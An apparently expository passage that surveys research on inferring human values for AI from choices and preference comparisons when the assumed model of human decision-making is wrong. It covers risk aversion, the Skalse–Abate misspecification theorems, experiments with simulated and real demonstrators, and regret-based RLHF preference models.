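Here $\beta$ is disappointment aversion, which gives extra weight to the worse outcome. The parameter $\rho$ sets how sharply the utility function $u$ flattens. For even gambles, Umar has $\beta = 0$ and $\rho = 0.5$, and Paula, who puts a weight of one quarter on the better outcome, has $\beta = 2$ and $\rho = 0$. Among the simulated people, $\rho$ ran from 0.2 to 0.95 and $\beta$ from −0.9 to 0.9, where a negative $\beta$ gives extra weight to the better outcome.

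The models saw up to 125 of a person's choices and then recommended allocations for 25 new budgets. For a typical simulated person, GPT-5's recommendations were within 5% of the best allocation after five choices but did not improve with 120 more. Kim and colleagues worked out which preferences would justify GPT-5's advice. The implied $\rho$ moved towards the person's true value, but the implied $\beta$ stayed near zero, so GPT-5 was in effect treating the person as someone who maximises expected utility. Claude and three standard machine-learning methods recovered both parameters over most of the range, so the choices did contain enough information to recover them.

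This problem is subtler than a designer choosing the wrong behavioural model, since nobody told GPT-5 to assume expected utility. Good average accuracy can also hide it. In Ellis and Huang's experiment with real people, the AI agent that saw a person's choices made the same predictions as the fitted expected-utility model 80% of the time and was about as accurate. The agent's accuracy was 2.6 percentage points lower for each extra Allais-type reversal in the person's earlier choices.

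*The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) estimates that every model it tested is risk averse when choosing for itself, though how risk averse varies between AI companies. Fine-tuning an open model brought its choices close to preset levels of risk tolerance. That helps only if someone has already worked out whether a level of risk tolerance is the right way to describe the person, and which level suits them.

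A person also can't always infer such an agent's preferences from its recommendations. Kops and Tsakas show that an AI's recommendations can all agree with a person's preferences while its own preferences differ. In one of their examples, the recommendations show that the AI ranks $x$ above $y$, but not where it ranks a third option relative to them.

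## What does theory say happens when the learner assumes the wrong rule?

As the choice among A, B and C showed, a learner that assumes expected utility can misread a maximin chooser without anyone noticing until the odds change. A simpler choice shows how large the error must be. The maximin chooser takes an outcome with utility 40 for certain over an even chance of 10 or 100. The learner sets $u(10) = 0$ and $u(100) = 1$ and concludes that $u(40)$ is at least 0.5, but the true value on that scale is one third.

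If the chance of getting 10 then falls to 1%, the gamble is worth 0.99 on the learner's scale. The person still takes 40, but an AI that maximises the learned function gambles unless the inferred $u(40)$ is at least 0.99.

The learner is wrong about both the rule and the utilities. The two errors cancel at even odds because the learner picked utilities that make expected utility reproduce the choice. The same utilities may not offset the wrong rule in other situations, because the distortion needed depends on the odds. To explain the choice, $u(40)$ must be at least 0.5 at even odds, 0.9 when the chance of 10 is 10%, and 0.99 when it is 1%.

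Observing the person's choices at more odds improves the imitation but makes the learned utilities worse. Suppose the learner sees the person refuse the gamble even when the chance of getting 10 is only 1%, and settles on $u(40) = 0.99$. The AI must then choose between an option that brings 10 with probability 10% and 40 otherwise, and one that brings 10 with probability 12% and 100 otherwise. Under the learned utilities, these are worth 0.891 and 0.88, so the AI takes the first. Their true average utilities are 37 and 89.2. The AI has given up more than half the average utility to lower the chance of getting 10 by two percentage points. A strict maximin chooser would give up nothing for that reduction, and is indifferent between the two options because both can bring 10.

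### A definition of robustness

Skalse and Abate give a general account of when a wrong assumption does no damage. Let $g$ be the function that turns the person's reward function into behaviour, and let $f$ be the behavioural model that the learner assumes. If the true reward function is $R^*$, the learner observes $g(R^*)$ and settles on some $R_H$ that would explain it under the assumed model:

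$$f(R_H) = g(R^*)$$

The model $f$ is robust to misspecification with $g$ if four conditions hold:

- Whenever $f(R_1) = g(R_2)$, the reward functions $R_1$ and $R_2$ are equivalent, so that anything the learner might infer is as good as the truth.
- Any behaviour that $g$ can produce is possible under $f$.
- If the person did behave according to $f$, the learner would still end up with an equivalent reward function.
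- $f$ and $g$ differ, since otherwise there is no misspecification.

A learner that assumes maximin can violate the second condition. If it sees someone who maximises expected utility choose option A over option B, and it already knows that the 40 outcome is better than the 10 outcome, no utilities can explain the choice under maximin. How the learner responds depends on its algorithm. The third condition excludes lucky matches, in which the person's behaviour happens to avoid exactly the cases that the assumed model can't tell apart.

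Skalse and Abate call two reward functions "equivalent" in one sense if they have the same optimal policies, and in another if they rank all policies in the same order. Having the same optimal policies is enough if the AI can always carry out an optimal policy. If it sometimes has to use a worse one, the rankings need to match too. Both senses compare policies by their average return, so both are versions of the welfare standard with averaging built in.

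### What the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate prove (Theorem 56) that a learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality recovers the right optimal policies exactly when the person takes every action at least occasionally and takes the optimal ones most often. The precise probabilities don't matter. If someone takes A 40% of the time and B and C 30% each, the learner correctly infers that A is best, even if the Boltzmann formula describes this person badly. Skalse and Abate think the requirement to take every action matters little in practice, because a sensible algorithm would treat an action it has never seen as very rare.

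The full ranking of policies is much more fragile. By Theorem 57, a Boltzmann learner recovers it only if the error is confined to the noise parameter $\beta$. If the learner assumes $\beta = 0.1$ when the person's is 0.2, it infers a gap of 5 between A and C and 30 between A and B, instead of 2.5 and 15. Both gaps double, so the ranking stays the same. The error in $\beta$ can also vary with the reward function, as it would if people chose more carefully when more was at stake. Other errors can change the ranking. If a person takes A 60% of the time, B 25% and C 15%, the learner still identifies A as the best option but ranks B above C. If A became unavailable, the AI would take B, which averages 40, over C, which averages 52.5.

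Theorem 59 gives the same result for maximum causal entropy, with the weight on variety in place of $\beta$. The two models of noisy behaviour can still favour different choices. For example, suppose two roads each lead to a junction. At the first junction, one turn brings a reward of 10 and the other a heavy loss. At the second, both turns bring 9.5. Without discounting, a Boltzmann-rational driver favours the first road, because its best continuation is worth more. A driver who maximises causal entropy with a weight of 1 favours the second road, valuing it at $9.5 + \ln 2 \approx 10.2$. A learner that assumes Boltzmann rationality would conclude from this second driver's behaviour that the second road brings more reward.

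A learner that assumes perfectly optimal behaviour has no margin for error. It treats the actions it sees as the complete set of optimal ones, so any departure from this assumption, under any reward function, leads it to the wrong set (Theorem 58). Even when the optimality model is correct, it can't recover the full ranking, except in the trivial case of one state and two actions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023), which first proved these results, places maximum causal entropy somewhere between the other two models in robustness.

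| Assumed model | When a wrong model still gives the right optimal policies | When a wrong model still gives the right ranking of all policies |
|---|---|---|
| Optimal | Never | Never |
| Boltzmann-rational | The person takes optimal actions most often | Only $\beta$ is wrong |
| Maximum causal entropy | A condition with no simple statement | Only the weight on variety is wrong |

### A noisy maximin chooser

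Skalse and Abate leave models of risk-averse behaviour to future work. But Theorem 56 applies however the person actually chooses, so it already covers a person who follows maximin.

A person might choose among A, B and C using the Boltzmann formula with $\beta = 0.1$, but apply it to each option's worst case instead of its average. They would choose B 78.6% of the time, C 17.5% and A 3.9%. A learner that assumes ordinary Boltzmann rationality, with the right $\beta$, would mistake the worst cases for averages and infer values of 10 for A, 40 for B and 25 for C, up to an added constant. The true averages are 55, 40 and 52.5, so the learned ranking is the reverse of the true one. When both sets of values are standardised as in the STARC distance, they are 0.98 apart, where 1 means perfectly opposed.

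An AI that maximises the learned values takes B, as the person usually does, and so fails the welfare standard. The damage from this misreading depends on the person's utilities, because maximin and expected utility often agree. If the best outcome of the gamble at the start were 60 instead of 100, its average would be 35 and both rules would favour the sure 40. The rules also agree whenever each action has only one possible result. Theorem 56 requires the person's favourite action to be optimal under every reward function, but Skalse and Abate show that if the true reward function and any the learner might infer all belong to some smaller set, the action has to be optimal only for reward functions in that set. A designer who knew that a person's safest option was always also the best on average could therefore safely assume Boltzmann rationality, but the designer would have to know a lot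 about the person's utilities to establish that.

### Wrong odds and wrong patience

A behavioural model also includes assumptions about what the person expects to happen and how heavily they discount the future. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 is indifferent between a reward of 35 now and one of 100 in ten steps. A learner that assumes a discount factor of 0.99 mistakes this impatience for a lack of interest in the later reward, and infers that the reward is worth only about 39 to them.

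Theorems 62 and 63 show that even small errors in the transition probabilities or the discount factor can be unsafe for a learner that uses any of the three standard models. If the transition probabilities are wrong, the learner can't be sure of recovering the right optimal policies, because next-state redistribution never changes the behaviour that these models predict. Potential shaping causes the same problem when the discount factor is wrong, provided that actions affect what happens next. Skalse and Abate call the result on discounting surprising, because researchers tend to pick the discount factor rather arbitrarily.

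Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that a small error in these assumptions can lead to a large error in the reward function. The STARC distance cannot be guaranteed to be below 0.5, however close the assumed discount factor or transition probabilities are to the true ones. A distance of 0.5 corresponds to an angle of 60 degrees between the two standardised reward functions.

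To see where the 0.5 comes from, suppose the learner is guaranteed to land within a distance $\epsilon$ of the true reward function. If two reward functions make the person behave identically, the learner gives the same answer for both. That answer must lie within $\epsilon$ of each, so the two can be at most $2\epsilon$ apart. But whenever the transition probabilities or discount factor used to compare reward functions differ from the person's own, some pairs that produce identical behaviour are at a distance of 1 or arbitrarily close to it, so $\epsilon$ must be at least 0.5. If the comparison uses the person's own transition probabilities and discount factor, the learner's differ from them. Some pairs that far apart then produce identical behaviour under the learner's model, which breaks the third condition.

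These are worst cases, and the errors can be modest when the rewards are modest. Suppose the learner knows that arriving on time is worth 10 to a driver, and that the driver finds the motorway as good as a guaranteed 9. The driver believes the risk of delay is 1%, so arriving late must be worth $-90$. If the learner thinks the driver believes the risk is 1.1%, it infers about $-81$.

Skalse and Abate accept that the theorems may not apply when the reward functions are restricted. If rewards depend only on the state and action, they can't be redistributed across next states. If only a single transition ever brings a reward, shaping can't apply either, although the discount factor then has no effect on which policies are optimal. Theorem 57 still applies within a restricted set. It implies that a Boltzmann learner with wrong transition probabilities can recover the full ranking only if those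 probabilities change behaviour in the same way as a different $\beta$ would.

### Caution as a distorted probability

Guarding against the worst case can look like a mistaken belief, as it did with the cautious driver in the simulator. The person who follows maxmin expected utility thinks that state 1 has a probability between 0.4 and 0.6. State 1 is the bad state for both A and C, and B brings 40 either way, so a probability of 0.6 gives each option its lowest average. This person therefore ranks the three options exactly as an expected-utility maximiser would who was sure that the probability was 0.6. Maximin is the extreme version, in which each option's worst outcome gets a probability of 1.

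A learner that assumes expected utility with a probability of 0.5 is therefore much like one that has the wrong transition probabilities. Theorem 62 suggests that its inferences could be fragile even when the person is only slightly cautious.

This is an inference that the theorem doesn't establish. Theorem 62 holds the person's transition probabilities fixed whatever the reward function, whereas a cautious person's apparent beliefs depend on which outcomes are bad. If we add 100 to every utility in state 1, state 2 becomes the bad state for all three options, and the same person now behaves as if state 1 had a probability of 0.4. The theorem's proof relies on pairs of reward functions with extreme rewards in particular outcomes, and those rewards could easily change which state is worst. For the Boltzmann learner, at least, Theorem 57 already shows that the full ranking isn't safe, since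 caution isn't an error in $\beta$. It remains unproved how large the error must be when the caution is slight.

### Very small differences in behaviour

Another kind of misspecification occurs when a person's behaviour always stays close to what the learner's model predicts but may not match it exactly. Skalse and Abate prove that a model tolerates all such small deviations if and only if reward functions that are far apart always lead to clearly different behaviour (Theorem 71). They also prove that no behavioural model has this property if it is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the reward function causes only a tiny change in behaviour (Theorem 72). Boltzmann rationality and maximum causal entropy are both continuous, so neither tolerates all small deviations.

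The problem arises when people have weak preferences. If $\beta = 0.1$ and one option is better than another by 0.1, a Boltzmann-rational person chooses it 50.25% of the time. If it is worse by 0.1, they choose it 49.75% of the time. These opposite preferences produce choice rates half a percentage point apart, and the learner would need about 40,000 observations to reduce the standard error of its estimate to a quarter of a point.

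Skalse and Abate point out that their proof uses only reward functions very close to zero. Few people are nearly indifferent to everything, and a learner is unlikely to infer that someone is. The person in the example would also lose very little from a mistake. The mistake looks serious under STARC because STARC doesn't measure the size of the preference.

Theorem 84 shows that requiring every reward function to have some minimum size isn't enough to fix the problem. Potential shaping can make a reward function arbitrarily large without increasing the differences in value between policies, so a large reward function can still give all policies almost the same value. Applying the minimum after removing the shaping would exclude this particular counterexample.

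### More hopeful bounds

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, reach a more encouraging conclusion. They too find that small biases, if an adversary designs them, can cause arbitrarily large errors in the inferred reward. But under further assumptions they prove that the error grows at most in proportion to the error in the behavioural model. If $\theta^*$ are the true parameters of the reward function and $\hat\theta$ are those that best fit the person's behaviour, the bound has the form

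$$\lVert \hat\theta - \theta^* \rVert^2 \le \frac{2}{c}\; D(\pi^* \,\Vert\, \tilde\pi)$$

$\pi^*$ is how the person behaves, and $\tilde\pi$ is how the learner's model predicts someone with the true reward parameters would behave. $D$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how badly one probability distribution approximates another, averaged over the situations in the data. The number $c$ measures how sharply the fit worsens as the parameters move away from their best values.

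Suppose one option is better than another by 1, and the learner assumes Boltzmann rationality with $\beta = 1$. Under this model, the person would take the better option 73.1% of the time, but they actually take it 75% of the time. The learner infers a gap of 1.10, so the slightly wrong model leads to only a slightly wrong reward. The squared error is 0.0097. The divergence is 0.00093 and $c$ is about 0.19, so the bound on the squared error is 0.0099.

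The bound needs $c$ to be above zero, a condition called strong log-concavity. This condition is barely met when choices are clear-cut. If the person takes the better option 99.9% of the time, the learner infers a gap of 6.9, and at 99.99% it infers 9.2. The inferred gap grows by a third even though the behaviour hardly changes, because $c$ is only about 0.0001 in this range. Hong and colleagues describe a case in which the condition fails altogether.

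They also derive bounds on the reward error when a person plans with transition probabilities or a discount factor different from those the learner assumes. In both cases, the error shrinks as the difference shrinks, which seems to contradict Theorems 62 and 63.

Skalse and Abate raise three objections to Hong and colleagues' analysis. First, it measures error by the ordinary distance between reward functions, which can be tiny even when two reward functions rank every policy in opposite orders. Second, it assumes that a single reward function fits the data best, which is rarely true. Third, it leaves open whether strong log-concavity is typical.

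The last two objections largely explain the apparent contradiction. Under Boltzmann rationality, shaping a reward function leaves the predicted behaviour unchanged, so the fit is flat in that direction and $c$ is zero. The bound can apply only if the designers describe rewards in a way that excludes shaping and redistribution, perhaps as a weighted sum of a few well-chosen features. Hong and colleagues therefore show that small modelling errors are manageable once something else has resolved the ambiguity. Their result is useful to a designer who already trusts the chosen features, but it is not evidence that those features are the right ones.

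The bound is also of little use when the person follows a different rule altogether, though it is more informative when the two rules nearly agree. For the noisy maximin chooser, the divergence between the real behaviour and the Boltzmann prediction is about 1.3. Predicting a fair coin when the coin always lands heads gives a divergence of only 0.69. A bound proportional to a divergence as large as 1.3 allows a very wrong reward function, such as the reversed ranking that the learner infers.

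### Demonstrators with a known shortfall

Another response is to stop modelling how people choose and assume only a limit on how badly they do. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues (2026), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator*, study a learner that observes several imperfect people. Each person $k$ has a declared limit $\epsilon^k$ on how far their average return can fall short of the best possible. The learner keeps every reward function under which all the people stay within their limits.

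Each new demonstrator can shrink this set of reward functions but never enlarge it. The set always shrinks if the newcomer spends enough time, relative to their declared limit, on actions and states that nobody else has visited. How close the set comes to the one a truly optimal demonstrator would give depends on which demonstrators are in the data. One guarantee of closeness applies when some blend of the demonstrators behaves almost optimally and their declared limits are small.

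A second guarantee holds even if no demonstrator is near-optimal. It requires that, for every seriously wrong reward function, there is a demonstrator whose declared limit is almost equal to their true shortfall, and who would exceed that limit if the wrong reward function were correct. A finite number of demonstrators is enough. Tight limits are therefore valuable, because knowing that a driver loses 15 rules out more reward functions than knowing that the driver loses at most 50.

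Methods that rely on a behavioural model can fare worse with the same data. Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues construct cases in which their first guarantee becomes arbitrarily precise, while the error of a maximum-entropy method and of a method based on ranking the demonstrators never shrinks. Such methods are designed to find the best overall fit, so they tend to assign high reward to whatever people do often, whether or not it is a good idea.

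This approach is attractive for a learner that doesn't know the person's decision rule, because it can treat maximin as one more way of falling short of the best policy. But it still defines the best policy by average return, so it aims at the welfare standard and counts all caution as a loss. It also depends on setting limits that never exclude the person's real utilities. The maximin chooser who takes B gives up 15 on average, so a limit of 10 would rule those utilities out. To set the limit correctly, the designer must know how much the person gives up by being cautious, which depends on the very utilities the learner is trying to find. If A's better outcome were worth 1,000 instead of 100, the person would give up 465 by taking B, and a limit high enough to allow that would exclude almost no candidate utilities when the stakes were ordinary.

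## What have experiments found when the assumed rule is wrong?

The theorems describe the most damage a wrong assumption can do. Measuring the damage it usually does requires comparing the reward function a learner infers with the true one, but nobody knows a real person's true reward function. Asking people doesn't solve this, as Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) note in *Human irrationality*, because the researcher must then assume how their answers relate to what they want. Researchers therefore either simulate people with rewards they have chosen, or tell real people which rewards to pursue.

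### Simulated people with one flaw each

Chan and colleagues start from the Bellman equation, which a perfect planner solves to find the value of each state. The value is the average immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state, for whichever action makes this total largest:

$$V(s) = \max_a \sum_{s'} T(s' \mid s,a)\left[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\right]$$

Changing one part of the equation at a time produces eight kinds of flawed planner. A noisy planner replaces the maximum with a Boltzmann choice. Short-sighted planners discount the future too heavily or look only a few steps ahead. Others misjudge probabilities, exaggerate losses, or judge an experience only by its best moment.

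The pessimist, the planner that comes closest to maximin, multiplies the probability of each result by $\exp(\omega \times \text{value})$, where $\omega$ is negative, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. With $\omega = 0$ the probabilities are unchanged, and a person choosing among options A, B and C takes A. With $\omega = -0.01$ the three options are worth about 36, 40 and 45, so the person takes C. With $\omega = -0.05$ they are worth about 11, 40 and 28, so the person takes B, as a maximin chooser would.

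The main tests used 20 random environments, each with ten states and two actions. Three states had unknown rewards, each with four possible values, which made 64 possible reward functions. The learner watched up to 30 steps of behaviour and updated its probabilities for all 64. Chan and colleagues scored it by log loss, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the true reward function.

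A learner that assumed a flawed planner was Boltzmann-rational did far worse than one with a correct model of the flaw. It could also do worse than a learner that ignored the behaviour and kept its initial probabilities. In one example, a person who plans only four steps ahead walks to a small reward because a larger one is more than four steps away. The learner assumes the person considered both, so it concludes that the larger reward can't be worth much more than the small one.

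Approximate knowledge of the flaw was often enough to avoid this. In many cases, a learner that knew the type of flaw but not its strength still did much better than one that assumed Boltzmann rationality. So did a learner that confused the two forms of short-sightedness.

Flaws could also make behaviour more informative than perfect planning, provided that the learner knew exactly what the flaw was. This was true at some strength for every kind of flaw except exaggerated losses. It happens when the flaw makes behaviour depend more on the reward. On a small grid, a perfect planner walks around a hole to reach a reward of 4, whether a smaller reward nearby is worth 1 or nothing. A planner who looks five steps ahead goes for the nearby reward only if it is worth something, so the learner can tell from the path whether it is worth 1 or nothing.

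The same thing happened in a driving simulation with four possible reward functions. Drivers who planned seven steps ahead all merged between two cars in similar ways, and the learner gave the true reward function a probability of about 25%, no better than chance. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, that probability rose to about 50%, because those who cared most about speed drove off the road to overtake. A learner can use this extra information only if it has a precise model of the person's flaw, which is hard to get for real people.

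### How much reward the error costs

Log loss can overstate the damage. A learner that gives the true reward function a probability of 0.1% scores very badly even if the function it favours leads to the same actions. Shah and colleagues, who proposed learning the planner from tasks with known rewards, used a measure closer to the welfare standard. They had an AI plan with the inferred rewards and recorded the true reward it earned as a percentage of the maximum.

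The simulated demonstrators moved around 14-by-14 grids in which seven squares had rewards or penalties. The 12 types of demonstrator were an optimal planner and five biased planners, each with and without Boltzmann noise. The table gives the results for some of them.

| Demonstrator | Learner assumes optimal planning | Learner assumes Boltzmann rationality | Learner trains on known rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
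| Optimal | 87.3% | 73.9% | 86.9% |
| Short-sighted | 82.8% | 77.0% | 81.0% |
| Overconfident | 87.5% | 70.7% | 82.1% |
| Boltzmann-rational | 8.5% | 90.7% | 91.4% |
| Overconfident, with noise | 7.0% | 84.1% | 79.2% |
| Tempted by nearby rewards, with noise | 52.8% | 77.3% | 98.5% |
| Average of all 12 | 67.0% | 79.7% | 89.5% |

A learner that assumed optimal planning did fairly well when the demonstrator was biased but consistent. It failed badly with some of the noisy demonstrators, presumably because it had to explain every stray step as deliberate. Shah and colleagues suggest that consistent biases did less harm because most of the biased demonstrators still ended up on the best square. An AI that has identified that square can go there and stay, so mistakes about the other squares hardly matter.

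In all three columns a neural network did the planning, which itself reduced the AI's reward somewhat. When Shah and colleagues replaced the network with an exact planner that assumed the demonstrator was optimal, the AI earned 98.1% after watching an optimal demonstrator and between 87.5% and 98.9% after watching the five biased, noise-free ones. With an optimal demonstrator, using a learned planner instead of the exact one therefore lowered the reward by about 11 points, slightly more than ignoring the worst of the five biases did.

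They also tested a learner that was given no known rewards and did not start by assuming that the demonstrator was close to optimal. It earned 2.6% of the maximum reward, as Armstrong and Mindermann's impossibility result would suggest. Yet on new grids with the walls moved, it predicted 72% of an optimal demonstrator's moves, more than any other learner. The exact planner predicted only 26% of those moves but earned 98% of the maximum reward. Accuracy is a poor guide here partly because several moves are often equally good, but the reversal is still a reason not to judge inferred values by how well they predict behaviour.

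These results look much milder than those of Chan and colleagues, partly because of a difference in measurement. In their driving simulation, when a second inference method learned from drivers who planned seven steps ahead, the reward weights it recovered had a similarity of only 0.35 to the true ones, where 1 is a perfect match. An AI that used those weights still achieved 86% of the attainable return. With drivers who planned three steps ahead, the similarity was 0.999 and the return 94%. A very wrong reward function can therefore be good enough in the situation where it was learned, though not necessarily in others.

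### Predicting people who avoid risk

Some studies have tested on real people the assumption that humans are nearly rational, but their aim was to predict people's actions rather than learn their values. In *When Humans Aren't Optimal*, Kwon, Biyik and colleagues (2020) told people their rewards and tested whether a robot could predict what they would do. Each person stacked cups into a tower with a robot arm. A stable tower earned 20 points. An unstable one earned 105 if it stayed up, but it collapsed 80% of the time, so it was worth 21 on average.

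A robot that treats people as Boltzmann-rational predicts that they will build the unstable tower at least half the time, because under this model the option with the lower average reward is never the more likely choice. Most of the 50 people in an online version chose the stable tower. Cumulative prospect theory, which distorts both rewards and probabilities, fitted their choices far better. The better fit is weak evidence by itself, because Kwon and colleagues fitted and scored both models on the same choices, and prospect theory has several more adjustable parameters.

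The laboratory version is more informative because it measured how the wrong prediction affected the task. Ten people practised with the robot and then built one tower with each version of it. They chose the stable tower in 75% of trials, so the robot programmed to assume they would maximise the average reward often reached for the cup they wanted. With the robot that allowed for risk aversion, they finished sooner and the arm travelled a shorter distance. Both differences were statistically significant, but their size is uncertain because there were only ten participants.

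The error in inferred values would have been small in this case. A learner that assumed averaging, and knew only that the stable tower was worth 20, would conclude that the unstable one was worth less than 100, when it was worth 105. The two averages were almost equal, so a slight aversion to risk was enough to change the choice. When Kwon and colleagues surveyed people about stopping at a yellow light and gave them two options with very different averages, 93% of the answers favoured the option with the higher average.

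### Options the person never had

A learner can have the right decision rule and still be wrong about what the person was choosing from. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who notices only the expensive peanuts because their packet is flashy. A robot that thinks the shopper also considered the cheap packet infers that the shopper likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

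Freedman and colleagues simulated people demonstrating routes across grids containing lava and a goal. They told the learner that reaching the goal was worth 2, and it had to infer the value of touching lava and of each step taken. They then gave the learner a wrong list of the routes available to the person, and compared the reward it earned with what it would have earned with the right list. They tested 24 cases of each kind of error.

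| Error in the learner's list of routes | Was the best route open to the person? | Average reward lost |
|---|---|---|
| Some real options are missing | Yes | 0.04 |
| It has extra options that the person lacked | Yes | −0.04 |
| Both | Yes | −0.001 |
| It has extra options, including the best route | No | 0.23 |
| Both, and the extra options include the best route | No | 2.06 |

The median loss was zero in every row, so the averages come from a minority of cases in which the AI's behaviour changed. In one case in the last row, the loss was 24.7.

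The first two rows mirror each other, and Freedman and colleagues prove why. Suppose a person would choose the same route from either of two lists, one real and the other assumed by the learner. Swapping the real and assumed lists turns the learner's loss into an equal gain, so if both arrangements are equally likely, the expected loss is zero. A designer can't count on this, because people overlook things for particular reasons, such as dull packaging, which may make one arrangement more likely than the other.

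The large losses occur when the learner assumes the person turned down something better. In one case, the person could take only two very bad routes and chose the one with slightly less lava. The learner assumed the person had chosen it over several routes that were all shorter and had less lava, so it inferred that the person wanted long walks through lava, when the person wanted the opposite.

Freedman and colleagues suggest assuming a long list of options rather than a short one, which makes this extreme case less likely. But one of their tests shows the limits of that advice. They simulated a person who took "goal" to mean the end of the route and so never considered a route that avoided the lava but stopped elsewhere. When the learner added just that one route to the list, it lost 0.67.

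The list of available options matters even more if the person follows minimax regret, because the regrets depend on it. Suppose a learner knows that a person follows this rule and sees them choose C from A, B and C, but believes that B wasn't available. If A and C were the only options, choosing C would mean that the difference in utility between the 10 and 25 outcomes is larger than the difference between the 80 and 100 outcomes. The differences are actually 15 and 20, so the learner gets the utilities wrong despite knowing the rule.

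### Total reward or quality of decisions?

Much of the data that companies use to train AI comes from comparisons instead of demonstrations. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people look at two samples of behaviour and say which they prefer, and the learner fits a reward function to their answers. For tasks with many steps, the samples are short segments of a longer sequence. The usual behavioural model says that people tend to prefer the segment with more total reward. If $\sigma_1$ and $\sigma_2$ are the segments,

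$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\left(\sum_{\sigma_1} R - \sum_{\sigma_2} R\right)$$

where the logistic function turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a large positive difference into a probability near 100%.

Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, propose that people judge how good the decisions were. Let $V^*(s)$ be the best average return available from state $s$, and $Q^*(s,a)$ the best available after taking action $a$ there. The regret of a segment is the total that its actions gave away:

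$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \left[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

In the regret model, people tend to prefer the segment with less regret, and the same logistic function converts the difference in regret into a probability. "Regret" has its reinforcement-learning meaning here, and both models of comparison still average over chance.

Suppose each step has a reward of −1 until a delivery van reaches its destination. In one segment the van takes two steps towards the destination, and in another it takes two steps away. Both have a total reward of −2, so the usual model predicts that people will be evenly split. The first segment has a regret of 0 and the second has a regret of 4, because driving away wastes two steps and requires two more to get back. The regret model therefore predicts that 98% of people will prefer the first segment.

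The two models also differ in what answers can reveal. Knox and colleagues prove that total-reward comparisons can fail to identify the best behaviour in three situations:

- **No noise in the answers.** A safe action brings 0, and a gamble brings either a win or a loss of 10 with equal probability. Someone who compares total rewards prefers the win to the safe result and the safe result to the loss, whether the win is worth 9 or 11. The gamble is a bad idea at 9 and a good one at 11, so the learner doesn't know whether to take it.
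- **Tasks that can end at different times.** Adding 2 to the reward for every step changes no comparison between segments of equal length. But it turns the van's cost of 1 per step into a gain of 1, so the best plan becomes never to arrive.
- **Segments of a single step.** The answers don't depend on the discount factor, which can affect the best behaviour.

In the first situation the answers reveal only a ranking of outcomes, as a strict maximin chooser's do.

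Regret comparisons avoid all three problems. Given unlimited answers about every pair of segments, the segments that nobody ranks below any other are exactly those made up of optimal actions, which determine the optimal policies. In the gambling example, a person who follows the regret model prefers the gamble to the safe action when the win is worth 11, even in a segment where the gamble loses. This result guarantees the right policies for the environment in which people gave their answers, but not the right reward function, and it requires people to recognise optimal behaviour when they see it.

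To test which model better fits real answers, Knox and colleagues taught people a driving game in which a van earned \$50 for reaching its destination and lost \$50 for hitting a sheep, with small costs and gains along the way. After removing people who misunderstood the game, they had 1,812 comparisons from 50 participants. The average log loss was 0.62 for the total-reward model and 0.57 for the regret model, compared with 0.69 for tossing a coin. This means the total-reward model typically assigned a probability of about 54% to the answer a person gave, and the regret model about 57%. The regret model fit better, but both models left much of people's answers unexplained.

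The difference mattered most when data were scarce. With about 180 answers or more, both models always led to nearly optimal driving. With 18 to 90 answers, the regret model did so more often than the usual model. This comparison overstates the usual model's performance, because Knox and colleagues had collected some of the data specifically to help it. Without those answers, the usual model produced policies worse than random driving.

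### When a learner mistakes regret for reward

If people judge decisions but the learner assumes they judge total reward, it learns an approximation of the optimal advantage, $A^* = Q^* - V^*$, instead of a reward function. The optimal advantage is 0 for the best action in each state and negative for any other. In *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) worked out what happens when an AI maximises this function as if it were a reward function.

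If the estimate of $A^*$ is perfect, the AI gets the highest total in the original environment by taking the best action every time, because no step can score above 0. The function also makes learning easier, since each step's score shows whether the action was right.

Answers about segments of equal length can't reveal a constant added to every step's score, so errors in the estimate may put the best actions slightly above or below 0. If the van scores 0.1 each time it drives in a circle, it will circle forever. If each circle scores below 0, it will try to end the task, whether or not that is a good idea.

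Knox and colleagues tested this with simulated answers in 90 small grids. They compared an AI that treated the learned function as reward with one that simply took the highest-scoring action in each state. Performance differed in only 75 of 1,080 runs, and in 73 of these the score of the best circle correctly predicted which AI did better. Including segments that continue after the task has ended, where every further step has a reward of 0, partly fixes the problem. It pulls the scores of the best actions towards 0, though not all the way.

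The experiments didn't change the environment between learning and acting. The mistake could be more serious if the environment did change, because the advantage function records which actions used to be best but not why. Suppose a tunnel to the destination opens one step behind the van. The tunnel earns more true reward because it saves steps. But the old advantage function gives −2 for the step back and 0 for every step along the old route, so the van ignores the tunnel.

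Confusing reward with advantage has had little practical effect on chatbots so far, because companies have usually treated each reply as a separate decision and trained the model to give the highest-scoring one. The code is the same whether the score is a reward or an advantage. The difference would matter if a company added up scores over a long conversation or used them to plan several turns ahead.

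The regret model also makes the questionable assumption that people imagine perfect behaviour after the segment ends. Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025), in *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, consider a car that can take a short road along a cliff or a long road away from it. Someone who trusts the car to drive perfectly will prefer the cliff road. If training then produces a mediocre driver, that preference may lead it to take the cliff road and drive off the edge. In their model, people compute regret from the behaviour they expect of the AI. An experiment with human participants confirmed that changing their beliefs about the AI's abilities changed their answers. A cautious answer may therefore reflect doubt about the AI, which a learner could easily mistake for dislike of the destination or aversion to risk.

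### Changing the answers to fit the model

A designer can try to bring people's answers closer to the model instead of looking for a better model of people. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026), in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, tried three ways with the delivery game. They displayed each segment's total reward or regret, trained people to calculate one or the other, or changed the wording of the question. They asked which path had "better immediate outcomes" to encourage answers based on total reward, and which "reflects better decision-making" to encourage answers based on regret. A control group saw no figures, had no special training, and in the later experiments said which path they preferred.

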